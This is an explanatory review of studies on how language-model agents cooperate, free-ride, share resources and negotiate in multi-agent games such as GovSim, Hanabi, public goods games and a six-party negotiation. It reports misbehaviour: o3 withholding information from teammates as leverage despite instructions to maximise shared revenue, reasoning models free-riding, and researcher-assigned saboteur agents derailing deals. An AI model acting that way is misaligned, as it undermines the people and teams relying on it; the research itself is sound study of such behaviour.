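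In two-player games, both frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Gemini reached the best joint result in five of seven types. The other 11 models were small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most of them did well when the players needed to match, but several scored below −0.5 when the players needed to choose different options. Varying the number of options from two to ten made little difference.

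Each team game had two teams of two or three agents. With two options, nine of the 11 open models scored above the equilibrium in only some types of game, and eight of them fell below it in three of the types. With three options, those nine models scored below it in nearly every type, mostly between −0.07 and −0.26. The larger number of combinations may explain the lower scores. A team of three can split between two options in four ways and among three options in ten, so two such teams have 16 possible outcomes with two options and 100 with three.

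The models also ranked differently in team games than in two-player games. Mistral 7B had the highest average of the open models in two-player games with two options, 0.37, but was among the eight models that fell below the equilibrium in team games. Gemma 4 e4B had the lowest average of all 13 models in those two-player games, 0.08, but was one of the two leading models in team games.

Besides having more players, the team games have different payoff rules, and each team has to take another team into account. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so the fall in scores was measured only in small models. It's good evidence that a small model's score with one partner can't be used in place of its score in a team, but weak evidence about the strongest models.

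Malenfant's game about paying for information gives a cleaner comparison of pairs and groups for recent models, because the rules stayed the same as the group grew. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in pairs carried over to groups of ten, but Claude Opus 4.8's did not, because it mostly stopped paying to help the others.

### Adding players to a cooperative card game

The card game Hanabi allows two to five players, all on one team. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of clues to tell one another about colours and numbers. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Because this is a pure team game, free-riding can't explain a lower score in a larger group.

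*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams made up of copies of the same model. It used two main kinds of prompt. The minimal one described the current state of the game, and the fuller one also listed what each card could still be, gave strategy advice and told the agent to work through the probabilities. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points. All of them date from 2025 or earlier and newer models have since overtaken them, so the change in score as players join is more interesting than the score itself.

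Scores tended to fall as the team grew. With the minimal prompt, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with two, three and four players, but with five it scored 0.9 points below DeepSeek-R1. Grok-3-mini, with the fuller prompt, averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. DeepSeek-R1 with the minimal prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the fuller one were slight exceptions.

The rules of the game may account for some of the fall in scores. Under the standard rules, dealing to two players leaves 40 cards in the deck and dealing to five leaves 30, so a larger team has fewer turns in which to score the same 25 points. The measurements are also noisy, with only ten games per model at each team size. When the researchers replayed one five-player deal ten times with Grok-3-mini and the minimal prompt, a single early loss lowered the average from 13.2 to 12.2. That one-point drop is larger than the drop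 in the model's average between three and four players with the fuller prompt.

Scores can differ even more between tests. With two players, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 points in tests by Ramesh and colleagues and 6 on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench.

The paper also points out that its language models' scores fell less as teams grew than those of programs trained specifically for Hanabi, which dropped from above 20 points with two players to about 15 with five. But those programs played with unfamiliar partners, while the language models played with copies of themselves. A specialist program that played with its own copies scored at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five, a much smaller drop. In a separate test, teams that mixed a weaker and a stronger language model scored between what each model achieved with its own copies. For this game at least, a model's results with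 its own copies were a reasonable guide to how it would do with other partners.

### Predicting what 49 others will do

An agent's best choice often depends on how many others will make the same choice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied this with 50 agents that each decided whether to join an activity at a given price. Agent $i$ gains

$$U_i = \theta_i + \beta N - p$$

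from joining, where $\theta_i$ is what the activity is worth to it alone, $p$ is the price and $N$ is the number of others who join. The strength of the network effect, $\beta$, is the value of each additional participant.

They illustrate the equilibrium with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. The scholars' private values run from 1 to 6, the price is 4.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5. If everyone expects four people to attend, exactly four do, scholars 3 to 6. Scholar 3 gains $3 + 0.5 \times 3 - 4.4 = 0.1$, so attending is just worthwhile as long as the other three come. Scholar 2 would get $2 + 0.5 \times 4 - 4.4 = -0.4$ and stays at home.

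The GPT-5 agents didn't reach such a shared expectation. Without any record of earlier rounds, they expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. Their root-mean-square error was 6.7 participants out of 50 when $\beta$ was 0.25, and 14.0 when it was 0.75.

The arithmetic of the game helps explain the increase. If everyone's first guess is 20 too high, the number who would join on that basis is too high by $20\beta$, which is 5 with the weak effect and 15 with the strong one. An agent that bases its next guess on that number is off by about 1 with the weak effect and 11 with the strong one. With the strong effect, an agent therefore needs many more steps of reasoning to get close to the equilibrium.

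Seeing earlier rounds helped most when prices moved steadily in one direction. With falling prices and the strong effect, a longer record cut the error from 17.2 to 5.0. When prices swung up and down while settling towards the middle, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9.

The experiment shows that a capable 2025 model could misjudge a crowd, but not that the same model would do better with one partner. Liu and colleagues didn't run a two-player version, and they varied how much the agents' choices affected one another, not the number of agents. With one partner, the agent would only have to guess whether that partner would join.

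### Do the same models come out on top?

The models might rank in the same order in larger groups even if their scores change. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play the same 22 games, some between two players, some between two teams, and others among three to six players, each playing for themselves. Each model played only against agents running on the other nine. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, for each game and each family of games.

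No model was best in every game. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest-rated overall, came first in the Minority Game, where players gain by choosing the less popular option. It may have done well because its choices were less conventional than those of stronger models.

Some results carried over to groups. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, which need at least four players, the models' ranking was close to their ranking on two ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. In economic games, including bargaining and card trading, the correlations were −0.05 and 0.05, which is practically no relation. General ability therefore predicted fairly well who would win a group game of deduction, but not who would do well in the economic games. Only ten models were tested, most of them small, so both patterns could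 change if stronger models were added. The two kinds of game also differ in their rules and in how much the players can say, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of group size.

Game Arena, a public platform where AI models compete, offers another example of agreement between rankings. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess, a two-player game, and Werewolf, a group game. Google DeepMind, which makes both models, runs the platform with Kaggle. Both leaderboards rank models by how well they play to win, so they don't show whether a model that cooperates with one partner would also contribute in a group.

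### How many tests involve three or more parties?

He et al. counted how many games in their own collection and in earlier collections for language models have more than two players, and how many of those let the players exchange messages.

| Collection | Games with more than two players | Of these, games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GAMA-Bench | 8 | 0 |
| MAgIC | 5 | 2 |
| LLMArena | 1 | 1 |
| SPIN-Bench | 2 | 1 |
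| TextArena | 11 | 5 |
| MindGames | 3 | 2 |
| SocialGym | 16 | 10 |

Multi-party tests exist, but in most of the games with more than two players in the six earlier collections, the players can't talk to one another. Existing game collections in general are mostly single-player and two-player, according to He and colleagues. In CoopEval, the benchmark from Tewolde and colleagues, three of the four social dilemmas have two players, and the fourth, the public goods game, has three.

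Such tests rarely reach the leaderboards that developers and customers consult. When Tewolde and colleagues looked through three leaderboards in April 2026, they found two multi-agent entries, Vending-Bench and a group of knowledge tests on finance. Even this count was generous, because the current version of Vending-Bench, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, has one agent running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, but they are part of the simulation, and the score measures whether the agent can run the business profitably over a long period.

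The count has not improved on the leaderboard that is easiest to check, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Later in 2026, it listed 38 tests besides its own composite index, and none put several agents with their own goals into one environment. The closest were tests with a simulated user, such as 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent and a customer must both take steps to fix a telephone problem. The agent has only one partner in that test, and both want the same thing. LLM Stats' *AI Benchmarks 2026*, another of the three leaderboards in the original count, indexes more than 528 benchmarks. It still included Vending-Bench 2 in June.

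Game Arena wasn't among those three leaderboards. It had three games when Kelly announced its expansion in February 2026. Chess and the platform's version of poker are for two players, so Werewolf is the only one with more than two.

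## Do agents contribute to shared resources, and do stronger models contribute more?

The first well-known test of agents sharing a resource suggested that only strong models cooperate. This pattern did not hold in later tests with other games and newer models.

### Sharing a lake, a pasture and a river

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents running on the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. Each month they decide privately how much to take, then see what everyone took and can discuss it freely. The lake scenario works like the earlier example of 100 tonnes of fish, and the pasture and river scenarios use the same arithmetic. Each sheep eats one hectare of grass a month, and each pallet of goods a factory makes pollutes 1% of the river's water. If fewer than 5 units remain, the resource collapses for good.

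A group of five agents that takes 50 tonnes of fish a month from the lake collects 600 in a year, or 120 per agent, while a group that empties the lake in the first month collects 100, or 20 per agent. But an agent that leaves a tonne in the lake gives up all of it, and any of the five can catch the two tonnes it grows into.

Of the 13 models in the main results, all now long out of date, only five ever kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did so most often, in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4-turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). Four models, including Llama-3-70B, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run.

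Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor foresight. Models that were better at inferring what other agents believed also kept the resource going longer, with a correlation of 0.83. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also improved survival. If this explanation is right, more capable models should cooperate better because they can foresee the collapse.

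Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that the same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4-turbo, and found that translating the prompts into Japanese made little difference.

The newest results come from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified fishery. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and had to leave the game if its catch and savings fell short. In 29 of 40 runs, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still fishing, and in 21 of those 29 no agent had to leave. GPT-4o's figure is lower, but it also covers the pasture and the river, which were harder for models than the lake.

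The agents in this version also needed only 35 units a round, while the full lake could supply 50. When Rehm shrank the lake so that the total supply would barely meet their needs, and only if they saved early, it lasted in 8 of 40 runs. Only two of those runs had no starvation. The newer models sustained the lake fairly often when it could supply more than they needed, but rarely when it could supply just enough.

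### Habit or response to the stakes?

GovSim scores a group by whether it succeeds. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, showed that this kind of score can reveal little about why agents cooperate. They used a collective-risk game that earlier researchers designed to study group decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they each contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool, and everyone can see all past contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with probability $p$.

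If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has an expected payoff of $40(1-p)$. These payoffs are equal at $p = 1/2$. Below that risk, a group maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing, and above it, by contributing exactly 120.

A player who contributes $x_i$ to a pool of exactly 120 has no reason to withdraw as long as

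$$40 - x_i \ge 40(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad x_i \le 40p$$

An equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium only when the risk is at least one half. It is also an equilibrium for every player to contribute nothing at any risk below 100%, because one player's 40 units can't reach the target.

Suppose six copies of a model each contribute 2 units in every round at a risk of 90%. They reach the target exactly, and each keeps 20 units instead of an expected 4. An agent that had compared these payoffs would play this way, but so would one that always splits the target evenly across players and rounds, whatever the risk. Self-play at one level of risk can't distinguish between the two.

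Huynh and colleagues therefore varied the risk from zero to certainty. This is still not conclusive, because a very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove even a 10% chance of losing everything. They also looked at contributions made when the risk is zero, and when the pool has already reached the target or can no longer reach it. Neither caution nor concern for the group can justify a contribution in these cases.

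They tested five models from different developers, choosing ones that a company might plausibly run in large numbers. These are the self-play results, with target rates and payoffs averaged over all levels of risk:

| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
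| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible | 0.0 | – | 25.5 |

Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. GPT-5.6 Luna did not, but it contributed about the same at 10% risk as at 90%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time, but Grok's players kept a quarter as much as Gemini's because they continued contributing after the pool was full.

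Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six players who do this contribute 108 units in total, just short of the target. This also makes Qwen a bad partner for models that contribute exactly their share. Gemini never missed the target in self-play, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to contribute slightly more than needed, could make up for Qwen's missing contribution.

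The prompt told players that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. Removing the hint didn't reduce any model's contributions, and neutral wording left most zero-risk contributions in place. What did make a difference was adding that only the player's own final payoff mattered:

| Model | Units at zero risk | Units at 10% risk | Units at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
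| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With this goal, only Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't explain the other results. When the researchers asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping the units paid more on average, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but they still contributed about the same amount.

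The models responded to other players. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in its contributions, and the risk explained at most 5%. If a model had always chosen its most profitable reply, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

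Partners who always contribute 4 units fill the pool within six rounds. After that, Gemini and Luna gave nothing, Claude Haiku gave 1.1 units, Qwen gave 8.1 and Grok gave 16.2. The players had to add up the pool themselves, so some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors.

"Fixed habit" is thus a fair description of how most of these models treated risk, but not of how they treated partners. The study tested five models on one game, played ten times per condition, and none of the five is its developer's strongest.

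### Strategies for hundreds of agents

Calling a model for every move gets expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 2026). The program plays the whole game, so a group of 256 needs no more model calls per strategy than a group of four, and anyone can read the strategy before using it.

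Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies. Half of the strategies followed a collective instruction, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half followed a selfish one. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the players contributed. In the third, players harvested a common-pool resource either with restraint or intensively. Players couldn't communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round.

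Even the collective strategies didn't always produce good results. In the game where half the players had to contribute, groups using only collective strategies contributed too much. In the common-pool game, Gemini's collective strategies worked well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible welfare. In the public goods game, by contrast, Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every player was instructed to be selfish.

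Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games. The user then looked at one other user at random and copied that user's choice with probability

$$P(i \text{ copies } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user with the lowest possible payoff would copy one with the highest 73% of the time, and the reverse would happen 27% of the time. Small advantages can therefore spread over many generations. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

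| | Public goods | Threshold game | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Normalised welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In small groups, cooperators sometimes end up together by chance and earn more than anyone else, which encourages others to copy them. If half the users have a collective attitude, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of such users, while a group of 64 has practically no chance. Nearly all large groups contain a similar mixture, and the selfish members of each group earn more than the cooperators.

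The results of Huynh and colleagues fit this account, although they seem to contradict it at first. Imitation favoured the smallest contributor in a population of six but, at moderate and high risk, favoured Gemini's equal split in a population of 30. They changed the size of the population but kept the groups at six. When all six agents form a single group, they cannot copy a more successful group, and whoever contributes least always earns most.

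Two design choices by Willis and colleagues make the outcome bleaker. They asked for selfish strategies, so the simulation shows what would spread if some users wanted such strategies, not how often models would choose them unprompted. They also kept the multiplier at 2 as groups grew, so a player's own return on each contributed unit fell from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

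In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less well than other models. If poor foresight causes overuse of shared resources, we would expect reasoning models to cooperate better.

Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, members received 20 more tokens that they could use to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished. Members of the other group couldn't reward or punish one another. The agents couldn't talk, and the prompts didn't give them a goal.

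| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
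| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one. In groups where cooperation declined, agents explaining their choices were more likely to mention the Nash equilibrium or benefiting from others' contributions, while agents in increasingly cooperative groups talked more about the common good. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories, so these differences depend on one model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

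The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two sets of models also differ in their training and developers. The opposite pattern appeared in o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 as effort increased, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run in which some agents free-rode while most contributed heavily. Payoffs fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, and the agents used relatively more punishment.

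A model that avoids the group with sanctions has less reason to contribute. Without sanctions, a member of a full group of seven gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Part of o1-mini's low average may therefore come from the group it chooses at the start of each round.

### When helping costs nothing

In a public goods game, a free-rider gains by not contributing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used a setting without that gain. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy.

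The agent that submitted a task received the revenue, but every agent was instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue. The best policy is to ask for everything needed, answer every request and submit immediately. Since an agent normally asks in one round and submits in the next, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

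To find out what went wrong when models did worse, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. If the system makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to send what others ask for. If the system answers all the requests, they only have to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of what the program achieved:

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
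|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 finished a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, was only 0.16. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The result rules out a very close link between ability and cooperation in this game, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

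Doubling the number of agents to 20 hurt some good cooperators. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51% of what the program achieved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73%. DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10.

These models date from 2025. Newer capable models still differed widely in Malenfant's game, in which agents pay to inform others. GPT-5.6 Sol kept paying in groups of ten, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly stopped.

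### Selfishness, confusion or the wording of the task

The evidence of selfish reasoning is strongest for o3. It finished almost as many tasks as the program when others' answers were automatic, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. In the normal game, 39.3% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

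o3 seems to have treated a shared job as a negotiation. Withholding gained it nothing directly, so this wasn't selfishness in the economist's sense. When requests were automated, o3 answered about 62% of them, but a task needs four pieces. If each request had an independent 62% chance of success, all four pieces would arrive at the first attempt only about one time in seven.

Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category, but on weaker evidence. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and it answered 76.5% of the automated requests. Its output did fall from 50.4% to 17.2% when the system began making the requests, and a cooperative group should have benefited from better requests. But the larger number of messages may have overwhelmed it.

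Misunderstanding clearly explains some failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily when asked but made too few good requests itself, and GPT-4.1-mini did both badly. The early models that emptied GovSim's lake in the first month caught only a sixth of what they could have, which is a poor result even for a selfish agent. Grok 4.20 contributed to a pool that was already full, which looks generous but is just as wasteful.

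Agents can contribute more or less depending on how they interpret their instructions. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units under the original prompt and 0.3 with an added statement that only its own payoff mattered. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so one model could reasonably contribute nothing because it took the payoffs as something to maximise, while another could contribute everything because it took the "project" as a joint effort.

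This explanation works less well for o3, whose instructions did ask it to maximise everyone's revenue. Spelling out the best policy, including sending information to whoever asks, raised its output by 83%, but the group still completed less than a third of the possible tasks. Something besides unclear instructions therefore also kept the agents from sharing.

### How people play these games

In ordinary public goods experiments, people tend to contribute a fair amount at first and less in later rounds. The option of sanctions can reverse this decline. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues modelled their game on an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which many people avoided the group with sanctions at first but moved to it later. Guzman Piedrahita's team reports that contributions in that experiment averaged 18.3 tokens out of 20, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B's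 18.7.

People and models reached similar averages by different methods. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas none of the models punished more than it rewarded, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. It's uncertain whether a group that relies on rewards could deal with a determined free-rider, because each group consisted of copies of one model.

Huynh and colleagues report that in the original collective-risk experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it every time at both risk levels. Although this success rate makes Gemini look far more cooperative than people, its players kept only 20 units each at a risk of 10%, where players who contribute nothing can expect to keep 36.

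The choice of model and game helps explain why some studies find models surprisingly cooperative and others find them prone to defect. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models cooperated more than people, and later work in which reasoning models free-rode. Many of the cooperative results come from conventional chat models, which may have learned in training to contribute their share unless told otherwise. Those models also do well in games with an obvious fair split, where copies of one model can all arrive at the same number.

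Agents defect more often when their instructions emphasise their own payoff, when they reason about equilibria, or when others have no later round in which to respond. In CoopEval, for example, recent models mostly defected in games played only once. The same model can cooperate or defect, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when one added sentence changed its goal.

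## How do agents bargain, form alliances and share information?

Bargaining is harder to score than a numerical contribution to a shared pot because it consists mostly of talk, and a transcript doesn't show whether a concession was wise or unnecessary. Researchers therefore assign each possible agreement a value for each party in advance, then let the agents talk freely and score the agreement they reach.

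### Putting a score on a negotiation

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted an exercise from negotiation courses. Six parties discuss a large building project. They have to settle five issues, such as funding and location, with three to five options for each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret list of points for the options. Its score for a deal $\pi$ is the sum of its points for the five chosen options, up to a maximum of 100:

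$$S_i(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} s_i(\pi_k)$$

Each party also has a secret threshold $\tau_i$, and a deal is acceptable to it only if $S_i(\pi) \ge \tau_i$. One party, the proposer, wants to build the project, and another provides money for it and can veto any deal. A deal passes if it is acceptable to at least five of the six parties, including these two. Each agent speaks four times, and then the proposer makes a final offer. If the offer fails, each party gets a fallback score, usually equal to its threshold.

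In a smaller example, a developer proposes a stadium, the city pays for part of it, and residents live nearby. The three parties have to choose a site and decide how much to compensate the residents, and each party must reach its threshold.

| Site and compensation | Developer (needs 50) | City (needs 60) | Residents (need 50) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, none | 100 | 80 | 20 | No |
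| Harbour, half | 80 | 70 | 50 | Yes |
| Harbour, full | 60 | 50 | 70 | No |
| Inland, none | 70 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Inland, half | 50 | 90 | 80 | Yes |
| Inland, full | 30 | 70 | 100 | No |

Suppose the developer is about to offer the inland site without compensation. The residents would accept, but the developer can't see their scores. If the residents are greedy and insist on compensation, the developer may offer them half. This raises the residents' score by 30 and lowers the developer's by 20 and the city's by 10, so the total stays at 220.

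If the residents convince the developer that they will accept nothing less than full compensation, there is no deal, because the developer would get only 30 points, less than its fallback score of 50. All three parties then receive their fallback scores, which total 160. A greedy developer can also prevent a deal by insisting on the harbour site without compensation. That would give the developer 100 points but the residents only 20, so the deal fails and the developer gets 50 instead.

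Abdelnabi and colleagues assigned such roles through the agents' instructions. Cooperative agents learned that any deal above their threshold was better than none, and that they should accommodate others. Greedy agents had to get as much as possible for themselves while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed, and its instructions suggested isolating one party with proposals that the others might support. With GPT-4 in all six seats, the success rates were as follows:

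| Roles | Games that ended in a valid deal |
|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that would benefit from the project | 65% |
| One saboteur that chose its own target | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |
| One greedy party that wanted to restrict the project | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |

These rates describe GPT-4, which is long out of date. Each row also covers only about 20 games, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences, though not the fall to 27% with a greedy proposer.

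When some users have weaker agents than others, everyone can end up worse off. In these games, with the older GPT-3.5 as proposer and GPT-4 in the other five roles, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%, and every party did worse on average. GPT-3.5 agents in other roles could also score lower than GPT-4 agents had in the same roles.

### Could the proposer have managed alone?

An agent can sometimes find a valid deal without negotiating, so a high success rate may not show that agents negotiate well. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer the public description of the game and its own scores, then asked it for a final deal without input from the other agents. With GPT-4o mini, the full group of six reached a valid deal in 80% of games. The proposer alone succeeded in 90% when it had one attempt at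 working out a deal and in 80% when it could revise its ideas six times. Each condition had ten games, so the difference between 80% and 90% is one game.

The public description reveals much of what the parties would say. An agent can tell from the Environmental League's name that it objects to permanent ecological damage. Neighbouring cities want compensation of up to $600 million, so $300 million is an obvious compromise. A program accepts or rejects the final offer for the other five agents by comparing it with their thresholds, so they can affect the result only by influencing the proposer.

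This detail means that a greedy party other than the proposer cannot refuse a deal that meets its threshold. If the earlier drop from 81% to 57% was real, the greedy agent must therefore have talked GPT-4 into a worse offer. Conversation could then spoil a deal in this game, even though agents didn't need it to reach one.

García and colleagues also found that the main game has 77 acceptable deals, not the 55 originally counted. Of these, 62 are Pareto-efficient, meaning no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. All three passing deals in the stadium example are Pareto-efficient. So once a group has found an acceptable deal, the parties are mostly arguing about who gets what. A success rate doesn't measure this, so García and colleagues added the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

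The success rate is thus better evidence that a model can guess a reasonable compromise than that it can bargain. A game would test bargaining better if the proposer couldn't guess the other agents' preferences and those agents cast their own votes.

### Bargaining with strangers

Most of these games used self-play, but the Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested agents with partners that their designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams entered a final agent. Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a stronger one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as the code for its memory and the steps it takes before deciding.

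The agents described their actions in ordinary language. A component called the game master decided what happened as a result, and a language model turned the outcome into a score. There were five kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | Opportunity to cooperate | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends can spend the evening together | They prefer different pubs, and one may be closed |
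| Haggling | Fruit merchants can make profitable trades | Each wants a better price |
| Labour action | Workers can win higher pay by striking | Anyone who keeps working still earns a wage |
| State formation | Two villages can unite against raiders | Their elders must also satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality show | Contestants can agree to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Each can break its promise |

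The organisers placed each entry among background agents with fixed behaviour, such as always helping or cooperating only with those who cooperate. In visitor mode, the entered agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group. In resident mode, copies of the entry formed the majority and a few background agents joined them. The two modes can expose different weaknesses. An agent that always insists on its favourite pub might do well among copies of itself, which all behave the same way, but badly as a visitor. An agent that agrees to everything might fit in well as a visitor, but a group of such agents would be easy to exploit.

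The entries averaged 0.426 across 14 new scenarios, on a scale from the worst to the best possible result. Only five clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so some teams may have fitted their designs too closely to the practice scenarios.

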